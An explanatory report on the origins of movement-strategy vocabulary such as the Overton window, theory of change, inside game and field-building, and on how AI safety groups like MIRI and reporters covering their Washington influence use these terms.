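# Movement-strategy language in political reporting on AI safety networks

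## What do these terms mean, and where did they come from?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or systems that people can no longer control. Since the mid-2010s, a network of charities, research institutes, fellowships and think tanks has grown up around it. The American funder Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has paid for much of that growth. People in the network often describe their work in words from politics and philanthropy. They talk about shifting the Overton window, having a theory of change, playing an inside game, field-building, and looking for colleagues who are "EA-aligned", meaning close to the effective altruism movement.

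From 2022 on, political reporters in Washington, London and Brussels wrote about the network's influence on AI policy, and critics came to quote its strategic vocabulary as proof of a coordinated campaign. Coordination means joint planning or direction of actions, which is more than sharing a funder, a belief or a way of talking. The vocabulary's strength as evidence depends on what the terms ordinarily mean, and lobbyists, evaluators and foundation staff used four of the five long before anyone applied them to AI.

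### The Overton window

The Overton window is the range of positions on an issue that are politically safe to hold at a given time. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s while he was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he needed to explain to potential donors how a think tank could influence policy without running in elections or voting on bills.

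Overton began by ranking the policy options on an issue from the least government involvement to the most. Russell (2006), a former Mackinac Center intern who wrote the Center's first essay on the subject for general readers, pictured this ranking as a yardstick standing on end. Lehman (2009), then the Center's president, explained that Overton made the scale vertical, with "more free" at the top and "less free" at the bottom, so that nobody would confuse it with left and right. At any moment, politicians can support only the policies within a short stretch of the scale without risking the next election.

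Overton's usual example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling, but not charter schools, which take public money and largely run themselves. By the time Russell wrote, charter schools were well established. The lower edge of the window had also moved up, so a politician who wanted to restrict home schooling would now suffer politically.

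Read as a description, this is a modest claim that politicians mostly follow public opinion. Lehman held that policy change follows political change, which follows social change, and that politicians rarely move the window alone. The Mackinac Center still attributes most movement to the slow evolution of social norms, which are hard to control from above. Someone who says in this sense that the window has shifted is describing public opinion, and could equally say that an idea has gone mainstream.

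Shifting the window was part of the idea from early on. Russell advised a think tank whose favoured policy lay outside the window to "shift the window" through research, educating legislators and the public, and showing how things could be done differently. After Overton died in a plane crash in 2003, Lehman and his colleagues named the idea after him, and Lehman presented it dozens of times, mainly to think tank professionals. The New Republic traced the phrase's later use in an article published during the 2016 presidential race. In 2006 the conservative writer Josh Treviño praised the "conscious decision" to shift the window on schooling. In 2010 the broadcaster Glenn Beck made it the villain's scheme in a thriller, *The Overton Window*, which sold 329,000 copies in six months. One of Beck's characters explains that putting a false extreme at each end makes the choices in the middle look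 moderate.

That decoy is much more sinister than anything in Russell or Lehman. The New Republic credits Overton with the view that arguing openly for an "unthinkable" idea works better than asking for small steps, but adds that he never wrote the concept down, which makes the attribution hard to check. Even so, arguing sincerely for an unpopular position is different from planting a decoy. The magazine complained that, since Beck, talk of the window "moving" has implied unfair tampering with the consensus, whereas people used to speak simply of shifts in public opinion. A reader who finds the phrase in a strategy document has to work out from the surrounding sentences which of these meanings the writer intended.

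The description and the tactic are seldom separate in real cases. The Center's favourite recent example is drunk driving, where social norms changed slowly and an organised group worked hard to change them. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after her daughter's death, and lobbied for a higher drinking age and lower blood-alcohol limits. All fifty American states now have tough penalties, and a politician who proposed weaker ones would be very unpopular.

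The phrase "Overton window" has since become loose enough for GQ to apply it to men's shoes. In examples from one autumn, the Mackinac Center found technology commentators who worried that the window kept them from raising concerns about AI. These commentators saw the window as a barrier, whereas some AI safety groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, have written about moving it.

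### Theory of change

A theory of change is a stated chain of steps by which an organisation expects its activities to produce its goal. The term comes from programme evaluation, the branch of social research that tests whether social programmes work. In the early 1990s, American foundations were funding projects to reform a poor neighbourhood's schools, health care, housing and job market together, and evaluators struggled to judge them. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, a 1995 chapter, Weiss proposed that evaluators start by writing down the assumptions behind a programme and then check each one.

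Carol Weiss's example was a job-training scheme for disadvantaged young people. For the scheme to work, training must be available somewhere they can reach, and they must hear of it, sign up, attend and learn. They must then look for work, find jobs with adequate pay in the trade they studied, persuade employers to hire them, and stay. Any of these steps can fail, and Weiss thought the number of steps explained why such programmes achieve so little. In the best cases, participants' employment rate is perhaps 5 to 10 percent higher than that of non-participants. Listing the steps also reveals rival explanations. If young people are out of work because the local economy has few entry-level jobs, lessons in punctuality will not help them much.

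Anderson (2004), in *Theory of Change as a Tool for Strategic Planning*, credits Weiss with popularising the term "theory of change" and describes how the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, used it. Planners at Aspen's Roundtable on Community Change started from the long-term goal and worked backwards to the first activity, asking what would have to be true just before each stage. They also wrote out why they expected each step to lead to the next.

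Theory of change, once a tool for judging programmes after the fact, became a way to plan them, and soon to apply for money. In 2001 the Wallace Foundation gave twelve organisations $75,000 each to plan projects on children's learning outside school, and trained them to build their proposals on a theory of change. The foundation wanted grantees to commit to results it could hold them to. It never wrote its own theory of change for the initiative, and Anderson judged that it had failed its own test of accountability. The method also spread among British funders. In the early 2010s, DFID's *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in International development* announced a commissioned review, which found that people in the aid world increasingly treated the method as essential. The University of Warwick's *Theory of Change*, a guide for researchers, notes that calls from a large government research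 fund increasingly require applicants to supply one.

An organisation may have a theory of change because it had to supply one on a form, but the steps name the people it hopes to influence and the means it intends to use. Some people also use the phrase more loosely, for any general account of how change happens, as Lehman did when he called Overton's window "a theory of change".

### Inside game and outside game

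"Inside game" and "outside game" are trade terms that no one person invented. An inside game seeks influence from within governments, companies and elite circles, while an outside game puts public pressure on them. In CalMatters' *A lobbying rule to catch up with the times* (2016), lobbyists in Sacramento, California's capital, describe the inside game as testifying at hearings, meeting with legislative staff and talking to a lawmaker in the corridor before a vote. Their outside game consists of advertisements, rallies and appeals to voters to call their representatives. It grew after term limits arrived in the 1990s, because lobbyists could no longer count on long friendships with legislators. Among the state's ten biggest spenders on lobbying, the catch-all "other" category, which includes much of the spending on the outside game, rose from 46 percent of expenses in the first nine months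 of 2000 to 77 percent in the same months of 2015.

Astroturf is related to the outside game but disreputable. The term describes a campaign that looks like a grassroots movement but that an undisclosed sponsor has organised and paid for. CalMatters described a borderline case from 2014, in which a group named the California Drivers Alliance campaigned against a climate measure that could raise petrol prices. One of its videos presented it as a coalition of small business owners, elected officials and working families, but it was a project of the Western States Petroleum Association, the oil industry's advocacy group. A link from the video revealed the connection, although the law did not require this disclosure.

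Political scientists draw the same distinction. *Beyond the inside-outside divide* (Colli, 2019) describes how research on lobbying in the European Union separates "inside" strategies, which involve direct contact with policymakers, such as answering consultations, from "outside" strategies, which work through the public, such as petitions or protests. Later studies found that most groups do both, although scholars had once assumed that a group that attacked officials in public would lose its access to them. Companies with more resources do more inside lobbying, while non-governmental organisations with more resources do more outside lobbying. A rich charity that worked mainly on the inside would be an exception to this tendency.

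For movement organisers, an inside-outside strategy involves joint planning, which the lobbyists' version lacks. *Develop an inside-outside strategy*, an entry in Beautiful Trouble's toolkit for activists, observes that negotiators and protesters are usually different people who distrust one another. It recommends "coordination, communication, and trust", so that negotiators and street organisers keep each other informed. Its model is Lech Wałęsa, who bargained with the Polish government during the August 1980 strike at the Gdańsk shipyard and kept reporting back to the strikers. A group that says only that it plays an inside game has told readers where it applies its effort, but not whether it plans with anyone else.

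### Field-building

Field-building means funding the people, training, institutions and jobs that a new area of work needs. Foundations have done it for a century and written manuals on it for some decades. *Ideas in Philanthropic Field Building* (Hirschhorn and Gilmore, 2004) uses hospice care as a model. The hospice movement combined a moral idea (death with dignity), a practice (pain relief) and a new kind of relationship, in which the carer was a partner to the dying. When the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation set out to bring similar care into hospitals, doctors were already protesting against managed-care insurers' rules, the press was covering assisted suicides, and adult children were appalled by what they saw in nursing homes. The foundation paid for a programme that addressed these grievances.

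"Field building" implies coordination more openly than the other terms do. The James Irvine Foundation commissioned *The Strong Field Framework* (2009) from Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits, so that funders could see where a field was weak before spending on it. Bridgespan's *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (2020) equated building a field with "meaningful, intentional coordination" among those who work in it. In *Field Building on Multiple Timescales*, Bridgespan uses tobacco control as an example, describing how the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid for public persuasion and helped launch the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which then tied the field together and pressed for higher state taxes and tighter federal rules. Both organizations did this openly, and few people now object to the result.

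Open Philanthropy studied such precedents for its own use. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) chose cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as the funder saw it in mid-2016. His main conclusion was that most of the obvious methods have been tried and that they often work. These methods include funding workshops, fellowships, courses and professorships to grow an academic field, or student clubs, local gatherings and popular media to grow an advocacy movement. He estimated that $10 million to $20 million spent from the late 1960s through the 1970s had probably played a major part in moving authority over medical ethics from doctors to the new profession of bioethicists.

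The best-known case in his survey is the conservative legal movement in the United States. His account draws largely on Steven Teles's 2008 history, and he limited himself to less than ten hours on the subject. In the 1970s liberals dominated the law schools and the public-interest law firms. Henry Manne, a legal scholar and skilled fundraiser, ran seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. The John M. Olin Foundation paid for centres of law and economics at elite universities. Conservative students founded the Federalist Society, whose debates and conferences brought like-minded lawyers together. Teles called law and economics the most successful intellectual movement in American law in thirty years, and Olin and its allies spent relatively little on it, at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989.

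The donors planned some of this. A critical report in 1980 persuaded several conservative foundations to change course, and Olin eventually coordinated its spending with other large donors. But Teles warned imitators against expecting too much from "grand planning". The patrons who succeeded had funded many uncertain projects, backed individuals they trusted and learned from failure. The networks that later helped to fill judgeships were by-products of seminars that people attended because they found them stimulating. Among Muehlhauser's other cases, American environmentalism grew mostly on small donations, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in hope of revival, hardly grew at all, perhaps because its advocates sought press coverage before they had done much science. The term "field-building" covers all these histories, including some that no single funder directed.

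### "Aligned", effective altruism and its main funder

The fifth term is newer and comes from inside the movement. Effective altruists call someone who shares their aims "aligned" or "value-aligned". A charity that advertises for an aligned operations manager wants someone who would make the same trade-offs as its founders when there is no one to ask. This usage is unrelated to "AI alignment", the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, although the two often appear in the same paragraph. "EA-aligned" began as this kind of insider shorthand. In news copy it can refer to belief, funding, employment or self-description, and reporters seldom specify which.

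Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among Oxford philosophers who pledged a tenth of their income to charity and American admirers of GiveWell, which ranks charities by what they achieve per dollar. Much of its early effort went into malaria nets and similar work in poor countries. Part of the movement came to give priority to risks from advanced AI, following reasoning reflected in the three tests that Coefficient Giving (2025) applies to any cause: how many individuals it affects and how deeply, how little money it already attracts, and how much more money could achieve. AI scores high on the first test because it might end in catastrophe, and it scored high on the second when few donors were interested. The funder also argues that the market will spend too little on safety, because companies collect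 the rewards of faster AI at once while the risks are distant and fall on other people.

The results of work to prevent catastrophes are harder to measure than lead levels in children's blood, because nobody can count catastrophes that did not happen. Coefficient Giving concedes that formal estimates of cost-effectiveness are less informative when the goal is to lower the probability of disaster, and it relies instead on intermediate goals and qualitative judgement. People who accept the size of the AI risk therefore have no simple figure to offer for sceptics to dispute.

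Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, and it says its grants since 2015 "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security". *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the organisation's change of name to its growing work with other donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that these donors supplied over $200 million in 2025. AI is one of more than a dozen causes the organisation funds. It has also paid for trials of a malaria vaccine, campaigns to build more housing in New York and California, and pressure on companies to treat farm animals better, so many of the people it funds have no professional connection with AI.

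## What did AI safety groups mean when they wrote about strategy?

MIRI published the bluntest of the strategy documents, the *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, on 29 May 2024. In it, MIRI's communications manager wrote that the institute wanted to "shatter" the Overton window rather than shift it. The next heading is "Theory of Change". The post appeared on LessWrong, an open web forum where people debate AI risk, and readers disputed the plan in the comments.

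### MIRI's plan to "shatter" the window

MIRI came late to public persuasion. When Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000, they wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and from about 2003 the institute worked on making such a machine safe. In December 2020 Nate Soares, now its president, admitted that its latest research push had "largely failed".

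MIRI explained in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published a few months before the communications plan, why it would now probably rank policy and communications above research. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME, which called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum later that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought doomsday was.

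In this update, MIRI used "Overton window" to describe both a change in opinion and a tactic. It observed that the release of ChatGPT seemed to have shifted the window in many groups, and it described candid communication as a way to bring ideas into the window.

"Shatter" makes more sense given what MIRI was asking for. It wants the major powers to stop the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems, worldwide. It expects ordinary legislative bargaining to reduce any such law to an ineffective compromise, so it thinks politicians have to believe in the danger themselves. In the meantime, it asks governments and companies to install an "off-switch", meaning international controls on computing power that would make a later halt possible. MIRI does hope that people will build smarter-than-human AI one day, once they know how to do it safely.

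MIRI wrote that having its measures "in the Overton window" would help even if they were not universally popular. Russell had given think tanks much the same advice in 2006. MIRI wanted the measures it asked for and was not using them as a decoy, as happens in Glenn Beck's thriller.

MIRI uses the heading "Theory of Change" to describe whom it wants to reach and the tone, channels and products it will use. Its main audience is policymakers, their staff and some of the advisers they listen to, particularly those with national security experience. It also wants to reach the general public, because elected politicians try to please voters. It plans to keep talking to technical specialists, whom it regards as its strongest advocates and the only audience able to hold it to a high standard.

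MIRI's channels were op-eds, podcasts and interviews, with books and video to follow. It distinguished "rock" content, such as a website that stays useful for years, from "wave" content, such as a talk-show appearance that loses relevance as the news changes. It imagined a stranger who hears about the danger on a talk show, looks MIRI up, reads a book and then subscribes to the newsletter. It planned a new website, a short book for general readers and an online reference for points too detailed for the book. MIRI announced its plan for a popular book more than a year before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

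Some of this fits Carol Weiss's idea of a theory of change, since it links talk shows to readers, readers to voters' demands, and those demands to legislators. An evaluator could check most of these steps, although MIRI conceded that it found the effect of its channels hard to measure. In the last and boldest step, MIRI holds that governments will pass and enforce strong enough laws if, and only if, policymakers understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone. It gave no example of a legislature that had acted this way.

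Several people had told MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, to stay well within the Overton window, and not to lose MIRI credibility by seeming weird. MIRI declined, writing that plenty of other groups were already being pragmatic and that audiences had grown numb to political speech. It also doubted that anything short of its full message could win the drastic measures it wanted.

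In the same passage, MIRI wrote that many people at the pragmatic organisations agree with it in private and give a watered-down version in public. This claim is more damaging to other groups than anything MIRI said about shattering windows. MIRI named nobody and gave no numbers, and it was explaining why its own approach was better, but it knows these people and was in a position to hear what they say. If the claim is right, some groups have understated how worried they are. They need not have coordinated, because each had the same reason to avoid looking odd.

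MIRI's mission update contains the nearest thing to an admission of joint work. MIRI's charitable status limits what it can do on policy, and it wrote that it works closely with people at organisations that are freer to engage in advocacy. It did not name them or describe the work.

Not all of MIRI's staff supported the change of direction. In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was the institute's greater strength in the medium to long term. She wanted technical evidence aimed at scientific advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies, and she expected more from influencing those companies than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years. Hiring was also difficult. MIRI wanted writers who argued validly and were "aligned with MIRI's perspective", which applies the insiders' sense of "aligned" to MIRI's own views.

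### Small wins or the whole message

There is a serious argument for the advice that MIRI turned down. In 2024, incrementalists in AI policy argued online that their colleagues relied too heavily on the metaphor of the Overton window. People rarely close a window by accident while trying to open it, so those who use the metaphor are slow to imagine a radical proposal backfiring. The incrementalists said an outlandish proposal can discredit its backers and their allies, because busy policymakers judge an idea partly by whether its backers look credible and whether others agree. They preferred the metaphor of a ratchet, since a small measure does some good in itself, is hard to undo and leaves less to ask for next time.

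The incrementalists' example was President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on their most powerful models. They thought it gave the government an office that collected this information, staff who knew how to handle it and a legal power that a later government could extend. They contrasted it with Yudkowsky's article in TIME, which said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. People in Washington kept mentioning "bombing datacenters" to them. Sometimes the comparison seemed to make a milder idea look reasonable, but often people treated it as proof that those worried about AI were extremists or did not understand politics.

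Others with long experience in Washington disagreed. They replied that Congress passes few bills and that those it passes tend to be very large, which favours ambitious requests. One advocate had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers outside AI safety circles what annoyed them about meetings. None complained of radical ideas, and the closest complaint was about visitors who did not understand why their proposal had stalled. This is weak evidence, because officials may be too polite to tell a lobbyist that a proposal is absurd. But the incrementalists had no stronger evidence and admitted that they knew of little systematic research on either side.

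The two camps agreed on more than their metaphors suggest. Both welcomed the one-sentence statement of 2023 in which scientists and the heads of AI companies ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both were glad that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google and spoken out. They disagreed over whether to demand drastic action by governments, and much of that disagreement was about how much time remained. If only three years remain, a 2 percent chance of an adequate law may be worth more than a series of small gains. The incrementalists thought that even with five years left, modest gains in 2024 and 2026 would leave them better placed by 2029. One earlier gain was lost in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order.

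One contributor to this debate suggested that the movement split in two. Loud radicals would push elites to act, while respectable staff in Senate offices would make small requests that sabotaged AI without appearing to. The proposal sounds conspiratorial, and a critic could quote it to great effect. But the writer was an outsider giving the movement unsolicited advice, and had begun by rejecting the aim of slowing AI down.

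Gabriel Alfour thought that the cautious camp had misread politicians. He devised the Direct Institutional Plan of ControlAI, an advocacy group that briefs lawmakers on the risk of extinction from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) writes that most politicians and members of the public have never heard of the problem. He thinks that think tanks worry about respectability and the Overton window because they treat the difficulty as one of persuasion. Experts had warned him that politicians could not hear about extinction or binding regulation, and some had recommended sticking to "current issues". His method is to get people's attention, with advertisements for the public and cold emails for politicians, and then tell them about the risk.

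Alfour cites as evidence the more than one hundred British lawmakers who have backed his campaign. Their support is a good answer to the claim that politicians will not listen, although lawmakers risk much less by supporting a campaign than by voting for a law.

How a group talks and whom it talks to are separate choices. ControlAI goes directly to lawmakers, which is an inside method, but with a message that cautious advisers considered unfit for insiders. MIRI is just as blunt but relies more on books and the press. A reader who finds "inside game" in a document therefore cannot assume that the group has softened its message.

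*AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to Beck's use of the window. Its author wants to "push the Overton window" until a pause in AI development is politically plausible, even if people finally choose a different policy. This is similar to a negotiator opening high, but the author states the aim openly and treats a pause as a real option.

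### Working from the inside

When people in AI safety write about an inside game, they often mean one aimed at companies as much as legislatures. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) applied the term to winning the trust of insiders at an organisation such as an AI laboratory and seeking compromises with them. In practice, the inside game has meant taking jobs in laboratories and government and talking quietly to the people who run them.

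80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, once published advice titled *Should you work at a leading AI company?* and listed the "possibility of shaping the lab's approach to governance, security, and standards" among the advantages. A critic who describes safety-minded employees as people placed in companies to change them from within could fairly quote that line.

The charity later became more cautious. Koehler (2024), in a forum post introducing the revised article, explained that the charity decided to revise it in May 2024 because events over the previous year had increased its concern about working for these companies. The current version of 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised in 2024) no longer lists shaping a laboratory's approach as an advantage, and its overall verdict is "it's complicated". The charity now says that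 a wish to influence a company's culture or decisions probably should not be a big reason for joining, though it can be a bonus. Employees might still act as part of the company's "conscience" by complaining internally, blowing the whistle or resigning, as some OpenAI staff did in spring 2024, but the charity warns that this often changes nothing and can backfire.

The charity's advice on working at AI companies favours jobs in safety research, governance, information security and the design of rules for releasing new systems. It warns against most other jobs there because their main effect is to speed up the technology the charity fears. It also warns that colleagues may talk a new recruit out of justified worries and that high pay makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it. The charity also counts effective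 lobbying among the useful things a responsible company can do, and has the impression that AI companies were instrumental in achieving Biden's executive order. Someone who took this advice could therefore end up advancing safety policy and an employer's interests at the same time.

Others in the movement reject even the cautious version. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* complains that effective altruist organisations praised laboratory leaders for years and that 80,000 Hours still sends them talented idealists. It adds that some of the jobs 80,000 Hours advertised had nothing to do with safety. Opponents of laboratory jobs also point out that a contract may stop an employee from taking an important discovery elsewhere, and they doubt that one more researcher would improve humanity's chances by much. Defenders reply that raising those chances from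 20 percent to 20.01 percent would be an extraordinary achievement for one person.

Quiet persuasion is harder to document than careers advice because the people involved do not publish their conversations. In April 2026, Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, ran *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a feature that argues a position. It describes years of private discussions between researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly. The reporter's own words include "inside game" and "theory of change", but "Overton window", "field-building" and "EA-aligned" do not appear in the article. Another Transformer report, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, also uses "inside game" in the reporter's own words.

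According to the April feature, people in the field kept quiet because they feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. The reporter thinks they were partly right, because *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the danger, helped lead to the founding of OpenAI.

Some insiders knew that this kind of secrecy looks bad from outside. In a survey about two years before the feature, 17 prominent AI safety experts discussed their community's mistakes and complained mainly about excessive theory and insularity. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, thought the community had put too much effort into fundraising and back-room deals. He wrote that an outside observer will find it hard to trust stated motives that lead to "the same outcomes as deliberate power-seeking". Ngo's point is a good one, and it applies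 equally to honest people and schemers, because both would leave the same trail of private meetings.

Douglas attributes the inside game's dominance to money and status. He writes that Coefficient Giving spends nearly all its governance money on the inside game and has never directly funded advocacy for a pause. One of its largest early grants bought a seat on OpenAI's board, and its influential former chief executive later joined Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Douglas has also heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly to get into an AI lab quickly. As he understands it, Constellation, an office shared by several safety organisations, withdrew MIRI's access because MIRI was too committed to the outside game.

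Much of this is one writer's impression, and he marks some of it as hearsay. He also denies that AI safety has a single strategy. He says people sort themselves by local incentives and the pressure around them, which would produce many groups doing similar things without anyone directing them. A commenter made a related point in response to Ben Landau-Taylor's attack on "the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers" in Palladium magazine. The commenter wrote that more and more people are realizing what AI might do, and that their reactions were never going to fit into one plan.

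### The revolt against the inside game

In November 2026 several writers argued that the inside game had gone wrong. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, criticized the movement for growing too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI, and wanted humanists to take the lead instead. Williams's worry that the industry has captured effective altruists is nearly the reverse of the complaint that they have captured AI policy.

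A former campaign manager who writes as themayadecline reached a similar view of the companies from electoral politics. Themayadecline ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York, then became an adviser at Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns on AI. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (2026) argues that any law that meaningfully lowers the risk of extinction will also lower the companies' profits, so safety advocates should expect neither OpenAI nor Anthropic to be an ally when such a law is debated. The post recommends using the populist left's message about corporate power.

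The sharpest dispute was over what employees of AI companies should do. Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read, had argued against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the idea that employees who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should quit at once and explain why to the press and governments. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes Alexander's alternative as a plan for the more responsible companies to build dangerous AI well ahead of their rivals, use the lead to make it safer and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and an admirer of Alexander since his teens, thinks this is in practice the same as a nationalist drive for American dominance in AI, because in both cases a group that trusts itself races ahead so that others cannot.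 This is an opponent's summary, and Alexander might well object to the comparison.

Advocates of mass politics want to leave the inside game for a different reason. They think it lacks power. Alex McCoy of the group Humans First told Transformer that safety arguments will never match the industry's money and political influence unless organised voters stand behind them. John Sherman, who runs a group that explains the risk to ordinary people, would start with what already worries them, including jobs, children and data centres. His "theory of change", as the reporter calls it, is to make unsafe AI bad for business. The movement is still small. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

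Sherman's career shows how uneasy the older groups are about this approach. The Center for AI Safety, the charity behind the one-sentence statement on extinction, hired him to run public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the work down.

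The commentator Anton Leicht argued against mass politics before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he warned that safety advocates were "summoning spirits" they could not control. He told Transformer that a popular movement would collect everyone's grievances and might drop the risk of extinction, which ought to be its central concern. It could also squander the field's reputation for expertise. McCoy called this attitude anti-political and answered that Congress will deal with AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. Polling supports both men. One survey found that the public ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, so a campaign would struggle to attract many people by leading with that risk, and could easily neglect it once it became popular.

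Some groups have declined to choose a single strategy. Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode at 15, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that her philosophy under deep uncertainty is "If you do everything, you will win." Others have changed their minds. In May 2024 MIRI wrote that it was not investing in protests, though some of its staff attended them. By March 2026 its president was addressing the crowd outside Anthropic.

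### Building a field

People in the movement have argued less about field-building, perhaps because the term covers so much. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as any effort to grow, shape or otherwise improve AI safety as an intellectual community. Open Philanthropy published its reasons for funding such efforts, including Muehlhauser's case studies.

*AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter, finds that donors concerned with AI risk focus unusually heavily on technical problems, such as opaque models and systems that do not share human values, and much less on social ones. A grant for technical research builds the field but does not directly help a bill in Congress. The chapter also describes a tension that the critics of 2026 would recognise, between promoting safety and helping leading laboratories advance highly capable AI. Donors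 get little useful feedback on whether they have the balance right, because the harms they fear may lie in the future.

Some practitioners are sceptical as well. The LessWrong post *Now what? Why field builders need more skin in the game* mocks the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which anyone who recruits two others has doubled their own impact. If everyone reasoned like that, nobody would be left to do the research. The post advises a newcomer to begin with what is in effect a theory of change, a map of the chain of causes that brings people into the field.

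The fullest outside study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, First Monday, 2024). They asked how social, intellectual and organisational practices create and sustain the AI safety community, and analysed four of its activities: online community-building through forums and careers advice, forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They chose these because they were interested in how a group forms its beliefs as well as in what it believes.

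The paper's central finding is that several overlapping communities, drawn together by effective altruism, concern for the long-term future and fear of extinction, have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Recruitment and research reinforce each other. The paper illustrates this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In spare moments the student reads papers on the forums about making those models safer, and eventually notices that the same community is shaping how companies, universities and governments think about AI. Money sped up this process in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many of the community's organisations and media projects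 before his exchange went bankrupt.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that members now work in so many companies, universities and policy organisations that the community will keep influencing the global debate on AI. This is a strong claim about reach, but it doesn't assume central planning. The student in their example makes each choice freely, for reasons that seem good at the time. People who share a way of thinking can also still disagree about method, as MIRI and the pragmatists do. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel groups in depth, including the "AI ethics" researchers who focus on present-day harms, so their study cannot establish whether AI safety is more tightly knit than other fields of its age.

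Universities helped make AI safety tightly knit. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Neither mentioned field-building, but when professors shun a subject, the people working on it have to find jobs, journals and colleagues elsewhere.

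The public record of this planning has at least one gap. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, based his essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* on a memo for that year's Meta Coordination Forum. People in the movement evidently meet to coordinate, but one published memo gives only one participant's side of the discussion. MacAskill argued in his that effective altruists should go well beyond traditional AI safety, into subjects such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of human power. He disagreed with two other camps, one that expects effective altruism to fade away as a legacy movement and one that wants it to return to global health and animal welfare.

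## How did reporters in Washington come to describe a coordinated network?

Reporters in Washington described a coordinated network based on grants, job placements and personal ties, and hardly at all on how the groups talked about strategy. On 13 October 2023, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico, in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Much of the later American coverage goes back to this report. It came out seven months before MIRI's plan to shatter the Overton window, while the Senate was holding forums on how to regulate AI. The report warned that the network's focus on long-term dangers might crowd out rules that technology companies would like less.

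### What Politico documented

The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Politico said Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed with Josh Hawley to require companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for two congressional committees with considerable influence over AI policy.

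Politico was more cautious about what the fellows did. It wrote that they "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". It cited photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate forum and an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks, but it did not trace any line of a bill to a fellow. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's office said its fellow worked mainly on biotechnology, and Blumenthal's would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

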